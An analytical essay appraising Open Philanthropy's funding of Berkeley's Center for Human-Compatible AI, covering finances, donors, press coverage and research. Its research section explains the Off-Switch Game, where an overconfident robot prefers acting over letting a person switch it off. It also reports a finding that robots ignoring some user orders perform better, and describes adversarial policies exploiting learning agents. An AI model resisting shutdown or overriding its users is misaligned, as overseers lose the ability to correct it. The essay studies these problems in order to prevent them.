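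CHAI took longer than expected to spend its money, so a lack of funds doesn't explain the shortfall. At the end of 2018, it had enough cash and promised gifts for about two years. A year later it had $4.65 million, more than twice what it had just spent. The staff were right that other money might come in, since CHAI's spending from 2018 to 2020 and its reserves at the end of 2020 total about $9 million, far more than the 2016 grant.

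The hiring dates fit this explanation. CHAI's assistant director, Rosie Campbell, started in October 2017, 14 months after the launch, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. Its first research scientist, Andrew Critch, started in March 2018. He had been on leave from MIRI to help launch both CHAI and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. By September 2020 the center had nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, about 30 graduate students and postdocs, and a staff of five, according to Russell's *CHAI 2020 Progress Report* (2020).

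Slow early spending isn't necessarily a bad sign. PhD students need support for years, so a cautious center director should keep a large reserve. A center that hurries to spend $2 million a year may also take on people it later regrets. But the slow spending suggests that the extra money from a larger grant in 2016 would have gone unspent for the first few years.

CHAI can't have paid for all the PhD students it counted. Founders Pledge describes it as funding and training 25 to 30 in the 2020–21 academic year. The center's entire $1.65 million for 2020 would have come to $66,000 for each of 25 students, leaving nothing for postdocs, staff or workshops. Other grants probably supported some of the students, so not every paper with a CHAI author was funded by Open Philanthropy.

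### Whether CHAI had a good reputation by 2018

The reputation part of the forecast almost certainly came true. By August 2018, leading AI conferences had accepted at least five papers from the center's core group, including two at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2017. Founders Pledge cited suggestions for donors that Open Philanthropy's staff made in 2017, and relied on Daniel Dewey's view that there was some evidence CHAI was helping the field grow. Dewey was Russell's co-author and so not impartial, but the forecast didn't require an impartial judge.

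The reputation part of the forecast was true but the spending part was probably false, so the forecast as a whole probably failed. Its Brier score is 0.25 either way.

### The research

Russell dated his progress report September 30, 2020, less than four months before the renewal. He was writing partly for potential donors to the center, so he presented its work favorably. He listed 14 main outputs, leaving out the work of the groups at Cornell and Michigan.

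Most of the technical papers develop what Russell called a new model of AI. It generalizes the cooperative game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had proposed, in which a robot has to find out what a person wants. CHAI later called this an assistance game.

*The Off-Switch Game*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, applies the idea to a long-standing worry about robots with fixed goals. Such a robot has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't reach its goal once it is off. The paper examines when a robot would prefer to leave the switch alone.

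Suppose the coffee robot has run out of milk and is thinking of taking a neighbor's. It believes there is a 70% chance that the person in the kitchen would be happy with this, which would be worth 10 points, and a 30% chance that the person would be unhappy, which would cost 10 points. The robot can do one of three things:

- take the milk without asking, which is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points on average;
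- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- say what it plans to do and wait, so that the person can switch it off.

The person knows what they want, so they let the robot carry on if they are happy with the plan and press the switch if they are not. Waiting is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 points. The robot chooses to wait, although nobody programmed it to obey, because the person can stop it when its plan is a mistake.

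The result depends on the robot being unsure. If it were certain that the person would be happy, taking the milk and waiting would both be worth 10 points, and it would have no reason to care about the switch. The result also depends on the person's judgment. If the person pressed the wrong button 20% of the time, waiting would be worth 5 points, still better than acting alone. At 30%, waiting would be worth 4 points and the robot would be indifferent. With these payoffs, the robot waits only if it thinks the person is less likely than the robot to be wrong.

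A robot can be confident and wrong. If it is 99% sure that the person wants the milk, and thinks the person makes mistakes 2% of the time, taking the milk is worth 9.8 points and waiting is worth 9.7, so it takes the milk. This is the better choice on average when its confidence is justified. But if the confidence comes from a bad assumption in its programming, people can't use the off switch when they need it most. Russell conceded that the result doesn't fully solve the problem of AI systems that resist being switched off, but claimed that it had "taken a bite out of" it.

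Choosing the robot's starting assumptions is also hard. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Russell's 2019 book repeats his example of a robot that concludes someone values paperclips at 80 cents, when the person values them at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. If the robot never considered this possibility, it can't learn it from any amount of evidence. But if it considers every possibility, it can conclude only that this person wanted a paperclip at this price at this minute. Russell acknowledged that nobody had a working system that could handle such cases.

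Other papers dealt with parts of the same problem. *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017) showed that a robot performs best when it neither obeys every order nor ignores them all, so companies competing on performance will face some pressure to build robots that sometimes ignore their users. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats a programmer's written goal as evidence that is reliable mainly in the situations the programmer had in mind. If nobody thought about stairs when writing the coffee robot's goal, the robot should treat stairs with caution, even though the goal doesn't forbid them. A 2019 paper showed that a machine can learn about people's preferences just from the state of the world. For example, an unbroken vase in a busy hallway is evidence that people have been walking around it on purpose.

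CHAI also ran experiments on the kind of learning systems that other laboratories were building. In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Adam Gleave, Russell and their colleagues trained opponents to exploit simulated players that looked robust in ordinary tests. In one soccer game, a goalkeeper beat the kicker by behaving strangely, without seriously trying to block the ball. This work is very different from assistance games, so it partly answers the worry that the center would stick to the method its founders had invented. However, most of the papers on Russell's list still used that method or something close to it.

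### What began before the grant

The grant can't be credited with everything on the list. Founders Pledge calls the cooperative game one of CHAI's most potentially significant achievements, but the paper on it came out before the launch. The same four researchers posted the first version of *The Off-Switch Game* on November 24, 2016, less than three months after the launch. They probably had the idea, and perhaps much of the mathematics, before Berkeley received any of the money.

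Critch's best-known result from this period also started outside CHAI. He proved that two programs with limited computing power can cooperate if each can read the other's code. Staff at MIRI had guessed this was true, and Critch worked out his first version there before taking the paper through peer review at CHAI. The center deserves some credit for that last step, since a result is more useful when other researchers can check and cite it.

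The work that most clearly depended on the center came from people who joined after 2016. It includes the papers on preferences and the state of the world, on robots that learn to work with people, and on opponents for learning systems. These papers would be the fairest sample for repeating the kind of review Open Philanthropy had done at MIRI.

### Students, workshops and a book

Russell named four former students he thought were likely to make substantial contributions. Dorsa Sadigh had become a professor at Stanford, Jaime Fernández Fisac had just started as one at Princeton, Hadfield-Menell was about to join MIT, and Rohin Shah had accepted a research job at DeepMind. This is a strong record for a four-year-old center, and Open Philanthropy had hoped for such careers when it made the founding grant.

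But three of the four were close to the group before the grant. Hadfield-Menell had written the paper on the cooperative game. Fisac became interested through a course on human-compatible AI that Russell and Dragan taught in spring 2016. Sadigh, who finished her PhD in 2017, came to the subject by working with Dragan. The center may have kept them in the field and helped them find jobs, but they would probably have done some of this work anyway. Shah is the clearest example of what the grant was for. He was a PhD student in the theory of programming languages who switched to AI safety and joined CHAI in fall 2017.

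Shah also started the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly email that summarizes new research on making AI systems do what people want. It began as emails within CHAI and went public in April 2018. Two and a half years later it had more than 1,700 subscribers and had covered almost 1,500 papers. It must have cost very little compared with the center's other work, and nobody could have predicted it in 2016. This somewhat supports Karnofsky's idea of backing people and a mission rather than a list of planned projects.

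CHAI held its first annual workshop in May 2017. Russell counted 30 participants that year, then 50, 90 and, when it moved online in 2020, 150. Just over half of the 2020 participants said they had made significant changes to their work as a result. That figure is hard to interpret because CHAI chose most participants on the recommendation of earlier ones, and people who enjoyed a workshop may overstate its effects. Founders Pledge estimated that in-person workshops cost about $1,000 per participant. At that rate, the 2019 workshop would have cost roughly $85,000, about 4% of CHAI's spending that year.

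Russell also reported that the committee admitting PhD students to Berkeley's main AI laboratory had noticed more applicants mentioning CHAI. Some of CHAI's own professors sat on that committee, but they were also best placed to see the applications. A record six new students joined to study with Russell and Dragan in fall 2020.

The center's most visible product was Russell's book *Human Compatible*, published in October 2019. It explains to general readers why a machine with a fixed goal is dangerous and how one unsure of its goal could be safer. The *Financial Times*, *The Guardian* and other papers named it one of the year's best books. A Slate Star Codex review praised it for making the risks of superintelligent AI sound normal, and argued that a book by a leading computer scientist proved something that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book couldn't.

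Russell might well have written a book without the grant, since he had been publicly warning about AI since 2014. It would have been a different book, because two chapters of the one he wrote explain his group's research. He also added the new model to the fourth edition of his textbook in 2020, which he could have done without the center.

### Smaller grants along the way

Open Philanthropy gave the center another $200,000 in 2019, before the grant's term ended. This came to $100,000 a year, perhaps enough for one more student or postdoc. Open Philanthropy named Dewey as the investigator.

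Open Philanthropy also funded CHAI's work through a nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, recommending $705,000 over two years for their collaboration. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)* dates the grant to November 2019. The money covered one year of pay for machine-learning researchers the nonprofit had hired, and two years of support for CHAI. Open Philanthropy had already supported the nonprofit in July 2017 and January 2019.

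A funder may prefer to pay through a nonprofit because universities are often slow to hire and have fixed pay scales, which makes it hard to recruit people who could work for a technology company. If slow hiring was the main reason CHAI spent less than planned, money for an organization that could hire quickly would have helped more than money for Berkeley. Paying this way also makes the center's finances harder to follow. Anyone adding up what Open Philanthropy spent on CHAI has to decide how much of the nonprofit's money to count.

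CHAI already had more than two years of reserves when it received these grants. Open Philanthropy never explained why the center needed $200,000 more. It may have wanted to pay for a particular kind of work without asking Russell to use money he had set aside for his students.

### The renewal in 2021

One of Open Philanthropy's options in January 2021 was to stop funding CHAI. CHAI had about $3.9 million at the end of 2020, less than two years of planned spending, and the six students who had just arrived would need support until about 2025. A final grant could have covered them. Stopping would have made sense if the staff had decided that the work wasn't useful or that other donors were ready to take over.

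Renewing at the old rate of $1.1 million a year would have paid for half of CHAI's planned 2021 budget and left Russell to raise the rest. This was realistic because the center had already raised money elsewhere. It would also have kept other donors involved, and with them some independent opinions about the work.

Open Philanthropy recommended another five years of funding. It now lists the amount as $11,955,246, after an unexplained update in April 2024. That is $2.39 million a year, more than twice the yearly rate of the first grant. If Berkeley took its standard 10.5% fee, about $2.14 million a year was left, or 97% of what CHAI planned to spend in 2021. The comparison is slightly rough because the 2024 update may have changed the total, but Open Philanthropy had moved from covering part of the center's costs to covering nearly all of them.

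The case for this was strong in some ways. The former students had good jobs, the workshops were growing, and the center needed funding committed years ahead to admit more students. Open Philanthropy wrote that the longer commitment and larger sum would let CHAI expand its research and training.

The case against the renewal came from CHAI's own accounts, which showed that the center had spent a third less than planned in 2019 and almost a quarter less in 2020. The pandemic did not cause the 2019 shortfall. More money might only have added to the reserves. Other donors might also have concluded that CHAI no longer needed them, which would leave the center more dependent on one funder than it had been in 2019. Growing reserves, a flat number of students and fewer gifts from other donors would have been signs that the renewal was a mistake.

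Renewing a center because it was respectable was also risky. By 2021 CHAI had the reputation Open Philanthropy had asked for, and it is much easier to check a reputation than whether a line of research is making AI systems safer. One of Prieto's example forecasts is an 80% chance that "we will want to renew" a grant. Such a forecast is useful for planning, but the renewal it predicts partly measures how much the staff like the grantee.

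Open Philanthropy published no review of the first five years with the renewal, and no new forecast, though it did name an investigator this time, Nick Beckstead. The staff may have done a careful internal evaluation, since renewals were when they usually looked back at earlier predictions, and Open Philanthropy had made it a priority in its plans for 2019 to examine its own progress more closely. In those plans, it said it saw hints of impact in criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, where its giving was most mature, but didn't mention AI.

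Open Philanthropy has recommended $17.7 million directly to CHAI, counting the two large grants and the $200,000 one. The $705,000 for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative brings the total to $18.4 million, not counting the nonprofit's earlier grants.

### CHAI after the second term

The renewal ran out in January 2026 if it started when Open Philanthropy recommended it, or in August 2026 if it started when the first grant ended. Either way, the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has had to decide again whether to renew. Students who joined in 2023 would need support until about 2028.

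CHAI's website still hosts the center's launch notice, *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016), on a page with a 2026 copyright line and a donation link. The only annual report in the site's menu covers May 2022 to May 2023, the middle of the second grant's term. CHAI's published reports therefore end too early to show how the center used the money in the last years of that term, how many students it has now or whether a third grant followed.

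## What the grant told other donors

Open Philanthropy published its reasons for the Berkeley grant, so any donor could read them. In December 2015, it had described its target audience as large institutional donors, in contrast to GiveWell's top charities work, which was for individuals.

A donor could have concluded from the grant that Russell was a good person to fund, since a funder with its own staff had talked to him several times and then committed $5.6 million to his work. If many donors reasoned this way, CHAI should have received new money within a few years from people who cited Open Philanthropy's judgment as a reason. A donor could also have concluded that AI safety had become respectable, and that worrying about it would no longer look foolish. This would have led to more gifts to AI safety groups in general, many with no tie to Berkeley. A third possible conclusion was that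 CHAI already had enough money. Donors who thought so would have praised CHAI but given elsewhere, and its other income would have stayed low or fallen after each large grant.

The size of the grant was a poor guide to how highly Open Philanthropy thought of CHAI. In late 2016, Open Philanthropy said that it often set the exact size of a grant "non-systematically and somewhat arbitrarily". It had chosen $500,000 for MIRI as the amount that best signaled its mixed opinion of the group, but its staff never said whether they also meant CHAI's amount as a signal.

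### News coverage in 2016

Inside Philanthropy, a news site about donors and their grants, covered the CHAI grant in September 2016 in *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. The headline presented the grant as part of a trend, and the article mentioned it alongside Musk's $10 million gift and Stephen Hawking's warnings. By the site's count, Open Philanthropy had so far given about $7.5 million to the subject.

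The writer saw a solid case for private giving, even for donors with no interest in effective altruism. The research was risky and had little other funding, and private donors could be more flexible than governments in a fast-changing field. Companies had plenty of money but also a motive to race ahead. The writer also expected prominent funding to weaken the "Terminator Factor", the habit of answering talk of AI risk with a joke about the films. This was the respectability argument, made to people who could act on it. But the writer gave them little reason to choose Berkeley. The writer listed the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute as further funders and left out Russell's estimate that he could eventually spend $7 million a year, so the center must have looked well funded.

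The Future of Life Institute vouched more strongly for Russell in its announcement. Conn quoted Open Philanthropy's praise of him in full, though the institute funded Russell and he sat on its advisory board. The announcement probably raised very little money. According to its *2016 Making a Difference Annual Report*, the institute itself received 143 donations that year, and only eight donors gave $5,000 or more.

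### What the staff advised individual donors

Each December, some of Open Philanthropy's staff suggested organizations for individual donors to support. In 2016, four months after the CHAI grant, Dewey suggested MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute for AI. The staff explained that when they wanted to fill a funding gap, they often filled all of it with one grant, which left little for individuals to do. A reader could reasonably infer that CHAI was fully funded. This was wrong in the long run, given Russell's $7 million estimate, but about right for the next year or two, when the center had barely begun to hire.

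Some of the staff's reasons for wanting other donors to support the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI also applied to CHAI. Open Philanthropy thought a broad base of support could make an organization more credible, and Dewey wanted the institute to have several funders. He also told donors not to treat Open Philanthropy's funding as decisive evidence about MIRI.

Dewey added CHAI to his list in 2017. His main evidence that it was helping the field grow was that a major machine-learning conference had chosen its paper on inverse reward design for a talk. He recommended sending small gifts through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) and contacting CHAI directly about large ones. But he didn't say how much more money CHAI needed or what a small gift would pay for, and the center wasn't looking for more that year, so his suggestion is better evidence of his opinion of CHAI than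 of its needs.

Dewey doubted that small donors could make good academic grants. He suggested a donor lottery, in which people pool their money and a random draw decides who gives the whole pool away. Someone who puts $5,000 into a $100,000 pool has a 5% chance of directing the full $100,000, enough to justify long conversations with professors. He gave examples of academic projects in Montreal and at Stanford that the winner could add to. According to Open Philanthropy, Dewey gave his own long-term donations to the Long-Term Future Fund, which his colleague Beckstead managed. Beckstead's list that year included MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, but not CHAI.

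The 2018 suggestions had no section on AI. Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote that several of the best opportunities in the areas he knew, including AI safety, now had less room for more funding, partly because of the funder's own grants. This effect is known as crowding out. He named no organizations, but CHAI fits the description because it had large reserves.

### Charity evaluators

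Founders Pledge is a charity whose members, mostly entrepreneurs, promise to give away part of what they earn from selling their companies. Its recommendation of CHAI is the clearest case of a donor adviser relying on Open Philanthropy. The first reason it gives is that Open Philanthropy, its "research partner", recommends CHAI. Founders Pledge also calls Dewey the expert it defers to, and discloses that it has received unrelated grants from Open Philanthropy.

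Founders Pledge also took its praise of Russell from the grant page, but it stated Open Philanthropy's comparison of Russell with other academics as fact, leaving out hedges such as "appears to us". A donor who saw Russell praised by Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and Founders Pledge might think all three had compared him with his peers, when only Open Philanthropy had.

Founders Pledge also named CHAI as one of four organizations in its report on safeguarding the long-term future, according to *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a share of their income to charity, lists the center too. Its listing, *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI)*, shares a sentence word for word with the Founders Pledge profile, probably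 because both took it from CHAI.

The yearly comparisons of AI safety charities on the same forum were more independent. They compared each group's research with its budget, and also compared its reserves with its planned spending to see how urgently it needed money. CHAI had enough reserves that its need wasn't urgent.

### Who else paid for CHAI

The largest known gifts from others came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises a few wealthy donors on grants. The main one was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In the first half of 2021 the fund recommended that he give $898,000 for Andrew Critch's work at CHAI. Tallinn also gave BERI $248,000 in late 2021, $168,000 in late 2022 and $631,000 in early 2023 for its collaboration with the center. Jed McCaleb, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency, gave the collaboration $250,000 in late 2021.

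As of June 2022, the EA Forum entry lists nearly $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and over $120,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2020 and 2021. The Survival and Flourishing Fund money is probably separate from the gifts above, because it is less than Tallinn's gift for Critch alone and the entry cites the fund's second round of 2020.

Small donors gave far less. CHAI's *Spring Donations* (2021) reports $2,330 from Founders Pledge and $17,746 from other donors online. Together, these donations would have covered just over three days of CHAI's planned spending that year.

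Open Philanthropy also sent some of its money through BERI. Besides the $705,000 for the collaboration, it recommended $250,000 for engineers to work with CHAI, probably in January 2019.

| Source | Amount | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, directly | $17.71 million | 2016, 2019, 2021 |
| Open Philanthropy, through BERI | $0.96 million | 2019 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1.95 million | 2021–2023 |
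| Survival and Flourishing Fund, earlier | about $0.78 million | probably 2020 |
| Jed McCaleb | $0.25 million | 2021 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | at least $0.12 million | 2020–2021 |
| Spring donations | $0.02 million | 2021 |

On these figures, Open Philanthropy supplied 86% of about $21.8 million. In 2022, the forum's total for Open Philanthropy was just over $17.1 million, about $600,000 less than it is now. The difference probably comes from Good Ventures' April 2024 change to the renewal, which would mean that the funder added money partway through the term.

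The record has large gaps. It leaves out Russell's earlier research grants, Open Philanthropy's July 2017 grant to BERI and any unannounced private gifts. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* lists CHAI but gives no amount. The Survival and Flourishing Fund may have recommended gifts to CHAI in other rounds. There are no known gifts from any donor after early 2023.

CHAI's accounts give a rough estimate of the funding missing from the table. Its spending from 2018 to 2020 plus its remaining reserves came to about $9 million. Open Philanthropy had directly recommended $5.76 million by then, so at least $3.2 million came from elsewhere. Adding all of that to the table would lower Open Philanthropy's share to about 75%, but some of it is already there. The true share for the whole period is therefore probably between 75% and 86%, unless other donors gave much more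 after 2020 than anyone has reported.

### Drawing donors in or crowding them out

The same accounts are the best evidence that other donors also gave to CHAI. Open Philanthropy supplied at most 64% of CHAI's money during the first grant, though its staff had known of no other likely large donor. This doesn't show that the grant persuaded anyone, because some of the other $3.2 million may have been Russell's existing research grants, and the rest came from donors who needed a center to exist before they could support it. In Open Philanthropy's *SF research event 2017-12-4 Open Phil half* (2017), Karnofsky said that very large donors could do things smaller ones might not be able to, such as creating new organizations. CHAI is an example, and it could have attracted the same later gifts if someone else had founded it.

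Tallinn in particular didn't need Open Philanthropy to tell him about AI risk, because he had co-founded both the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk before 2016. His largest gift was for Critch by name, which suggests he trusted the researcher more than the institution. Founders Pledge is the only donor adviser known to have relied on Open Philanthropy's judgment of CHAI, and its only gift with a published amount is the $2,330.

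Large donors don't seem to have left after the renewal in January 2021. Tallinn and McCaleb gave about $2.2 million over the next two and a half years, but for Critch's work and the BERI collaboration rather than the center's general budget. They may have wanted to fund things that Open Philanthropy's money couldn't easily buy at a university. Small donors had less reason to give, because the renewal alone nearly covered the planned budget. The spring 2021 donations were tiny, but there are no figures from earlier years for comparison.

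A small donor also had to consider how Open Philanthropy would react. If a large funder covers whatever is missing from a budget, a $10,000 gift from someone else in effect frees $10,000 of the funder's money for other groups. CHAI's grants were for fixed sums, so a gift made mid-term added its full amount to the center's budget. The gift could still reduce the next renewal if it left the center with larger reserves.

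Crowding out small donors probably did AI safety little harm. Those who followed Dewey's advice in 2016 gave to MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute, and MIRI could use the money sooner than CHAI could. The harm to CHAI was greater, because it came to depend on one funder. In 2016 Open Philanthropy's staff didn't want to provide more than half of the funding for 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, partly to avoid making it dependent. US tax law also limited how much Open Philanthropy could give some charities, because a public charity generally has to show broad public support. That rule doesn't apply to universities, so Open Philanthropy could legally pay for nearly all of CHAI.

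Gifts to CHAI are a poor measure of whether the grant made the cause more respectable. Tallinn also gave $1 million to David Krueger's group at Cambridge in early 2021 and $274,000 to Roman Yampolskiy's at the University of Louisville two years later. In 2022 and 2023 he gave $3.6 million, nearly twice his known giving for CHAI itself, to FAR AI, a nonprofit that Adam Gleave co-founded as a PhD student at CHAI. The center deserves some credit for FAR AI, since it trained one of the founders, but it is harder to credit the grant with Tallinn's interest in the field, which predates CHAI.

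Open Philanthropy's giving grew much faster than CHAI's budget. In March 2019, Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* put Open Philanthropy's total for AI at over $110 million, about half of it for a new center at Georgetown University, and called it potentially the largest funder of its kind. Donors who had read in 2016 that AI risk had little money behind it could now reasonably look for a cause that needed them more. Moskovitz has also begun to give through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, alongside Tallinn in many of its 2026 grants. The fund's list for that year includes no grants for CHAI, and a gift through the fund no longer necessarily comes from a different donor than Open Philanthropy's.

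## What the grant told machine-learning researchers

Open Philanthropy hoped that a well-funded center would make AI safety a normal part of machine learning, so it cared more about researchers' reactions than donors'. Any change in researchers' views has to be measured against what they already thought, and in 2016 they were less hostile to AI safety than Open Philanthropy had expected.

### Researchers' views in 2016

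In early 2016, Open Philanthropy's staff asked to talk with 35 AI researchers they didn't know well, and made a particular effort to find skeptics. By May they had held 25 of these conversations, about three-quarters with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies. Karnofsky wrote on the Coefficient Giving site that the staff had met fewer strong skeptics than they expected and that most people with an opinion were broadly supportive.

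The staff spoke to a couple of highly skeptical researchers, and a few prominent ones who they thought might be highly skeptical declined to talk. Between about 6% and a third of the 35 were highly skeptical, depending on how many of the ten missing people were. Researchers also knew they were talking to a possible funder, which gave them a reason to be polite. The staff became only slightly more optimistic about the cause, which seems about right.

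A larger survey that year asked about Russell's own argument. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, reported on the answers of 352 researchers, about a fifth of the 1,634 they had contacted. One set of questions presented Russell's case that highly advanced AI might pose a risk. It then asked whether the argument pointed at an important problem, and how valuable it was to work on that problem now compared with other problems in AI. The blog Slate Star Codex, whose author disclosed that he was dating the lead author, gave the full breakdown:

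| Is it an important problem? | Share | Value of working on it now | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% | Much less than other problems | 22% |
| Not an important problem | 19% | Less | 41% |
| Moderately important | 31% | The same | 28% |
| Important | 34% | More | 7% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | Much more | 1.4% |

Although 70% of respondents thought the problem was at least moderately important, 63% thought working on it was less valuable than working on something else. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* emphasized the more encouraging result, describing "broad support" among researchers for the arguments of AI safety. A Slate Star Codex post suggested that researchers might be like people who agree that they should give their spare money to the poor but don't, because it would be a lot of work and make them look weird.

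A simpler explanation is that researchers can consider a problem important but too distant to work on, as Karnofsky did with AI risk for years. The difference matters for judging the grant because a respected center can make researchers less afraid of looking weird, but it does much less for those who think the work is 30 years early. The best it can do for them is find problems worth solving today.

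The answers to this survey also depended heavily on wording. Researchers gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2062, but when asked about every occupation, they put the same chance at 2139. So small differences between the rows of the table mean little.

### How the press covered the launch

Karnofsky thought alarmist stories could make researchers who opposed regulation hostile to the whole subject. In the university's announcement, Russell dismissed the sentient, evil robots of science fiction. He instead gave the example of a household robot that is told to clean the bath and uses somebody's white dress to do it, because it doesn't understand that a clean dress is worth more than a clean bath.

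Russell also said that the field needed "cast-iron formal proofs, not just good intentions," a line that TerraSwarm repeated two days later. Proofs appeal to people who work on the theory of rational agents. Deep-learning researchers mostly find out whether something works by training and testing it, so they may have concluded from the line that the center was not for them.

The least alarming article was Khan (2016), *Could artificial intelligence help humanity?*, in the *Los Angeles Times*. It covered CHAI alongside a new center at the University of Southern California that planned to use existing AI on social problems, such as slowing the spread of HIV among homeless young people. Khan mentioned warnings that AI might overthrow humanity but added that experts saw this "nowhere on the horizon". Russell explained his subject with the story of King Midas, who starved because his wish for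 everything he touched to turn to gold included his food.

Carmichael's *How UC Berkeley's New Center Could Prevent a Military A.I. Apocalypse*, in the online magazine Inverse, opened with malevolent AI destroying humanity. Carmichael then interviewed Bart Selman, who was much calmer. Selman said that many researchers thought the risk was manageable, and he talked about simultaneous translation and household robots that would let old people stay in their homes. CHAI's *The Rise of Robots* (2016) links to a *Guardian* article by Olivia Solon. According to its headline, readers should forget evil AI because the real risk was "far more insidious." This is a fair summary of Russell's position, though the wording is alarming.

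Apart from Inverse's opening, the coverage avoided the alarmism that Karnofsky had feared. But someone who read only the *Los Angeles Times* would have learned that Berkeley wanted AI to benefit people, which nearly everyone in the field already wanted, and could easily have missed that the funder was worried about a global catastrophe.

### What the founding team signaled

Researchers who read the details saw that eight professors at three universities were involved. According to the grant page, six were full professors, Abbeel was an associate professor and Dragan an assistant professor. A full professor with tenure and a research group can lend their name to a center with little risk. Dragan probably risked the most, since assistant professors usually don't have tenure yet and depend on the opinion of senior colleagues, some of whom might have thought AI safety was an odd choice.

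As far as Open Philanthropy described it, joining the center didn't commit researchers to much. Abbeel was still leading part of a TerraSwarm project called the Human Intranet. Selman told Carmichael that the most concrete risk he saw was an arms race in autonomous weapons, whereas the center's proposed topics were all about human values. That race is a serious danger, but Open Philanthropy would have called it misuse, and inverse reinforcement learning would not stop it.

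Other researchers could therefore infer from the list of names that eight respected people didn't mind being associated with AI safety, but not that any of them would give up other work for it. This was probably enough to help a PhD student who was afraid of looking unserious, but not to persuade a professor who doubted that the work was urgent.

### The skeptics and Russell's replies

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, made the most prominent case against worrying about AI. In 2016 he asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American society, when they expected superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 of them replied, a response rate of 41%. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% thought it would never happen.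 Etzioni presented this in *MIT Technology Review* as evidence that most experts didn't see AI as much of a threat.

Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" in the survey, so his answer was part of Etzioni's evidence that experts weren't worried. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the same magazine, Dafoe and Russell complained that Etzioni had completely misconstrued Russell's answer. They also pointed out that Bostrom's book doesn't claim superintelligence is close.

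They were right that a predicted date doesn't measure danger. But dates mattered to Open Philanthropy, which based its priority for the cause on a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Etzioni's survey reveals little about that chance either, because it asked for one answer instead of probabilities. Someone who saw a 10% chance of superintelligence within 20 years and a 90% chance of it coming later would have ticked "more than 25 years", as Russell did, so the real disagreement is with the quarter of respondents who answered "never".

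Russell had answered that group a few months earlier in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (*Scientific American*, 2016). He recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" on September 11, 1933, and that Leo Szilard invented the neutron chain reaction the next day. The example shows that a great expert can be wrong about what is impossible, which is a good enough reason to spend a few million dollars on research. It doesn't show that Etzioni's respondents were wrong, since experts have also dismissed many ideas that really were hopeless.

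Other skeptics said that people could just switch a dangerous machine off. Russell replied that this assumes a superintelligent machine is too stupid to think of that possibility. CHAI's paper on the off switch later modeled this disagreement mathematically, which is probably the best example of the center turning a skeptic's objection into a research problem.

Two well-known researchers doubted that the advances of the 2010s were progress toward real intelligence. Yann LeCun, Facebook's director of AI, said that machines were far from having "the essence of intelligence", which includes understanding the physical world well enough to make basic predictions about it. Patrick Winston of MIT preferred to call the recent advances "computational statistics". If they were right, safety research on the learning systems of 2016 might not apply to later systems. This concern applies less to CHAI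 than to most groups, because its theory of a machine that is unsure of its goal doesn't depend on how the machine learns. But that generality also made it easy for people who built learning systems to ignore the theory.

Another complaint was that talk of AI turning on humanity distracted people from mass unemployment. A guest commentary in GeekWire made this case in 2016, as the White House was starting a series of workshops on AI, and called it far-fetched that AI systems would turn on humanity by themselves. But Russell's research priorities had covered jobs too, and he later tried to connect the near and distant problems. He told the NZ Herald that the fossil fuel industry could be seen as an AI system with a fixed objective, maximizing its profit, and that it had outwitted the rest of the human race.

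The comparison cleverly shows that badly chosen goals already do damage. But governments tax and regulate companies, so people who care about those harms may reasonably prefer to work on them directly, as some still do. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, quotes one who was more worried about "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" and another who insisted that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all!"

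### Grants to other university groups

Open Philanthropy went on to fund other professors, usually ones with stronger reputations in machine learning than in AI safety:

| Recipients | Award date | Amount and term | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percy Liang, Stanford | May 2017 | $1.34 million, 4 years | $334,000 |
| Yoshua Bengio, Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup, Montreal | July 2017 | $2.4 million, 4 years | $600,000 |
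| Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, Berkeley | October 2017 | $1.45 million, 4 years | $363,000 |
| Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar, Berkeley | November 2018 | $1.15 million, 3 years | $382,000 |
| Jacob Steinhardt, Berkeley | December 2019 | $1.11 million, 3 years | $370,000 |

These five grants total $7.4 million, more than CHAI's founding grant. Half of that went to Berkeley, where Dragan and Abbeel were founders of CHAI, and Steinhardt had been a technical advisor to the funder. The list is therefore weaker evidence that AI safety was spreading through academia than it looks. The grants in Montreal and at Stanford are the interesting ones.

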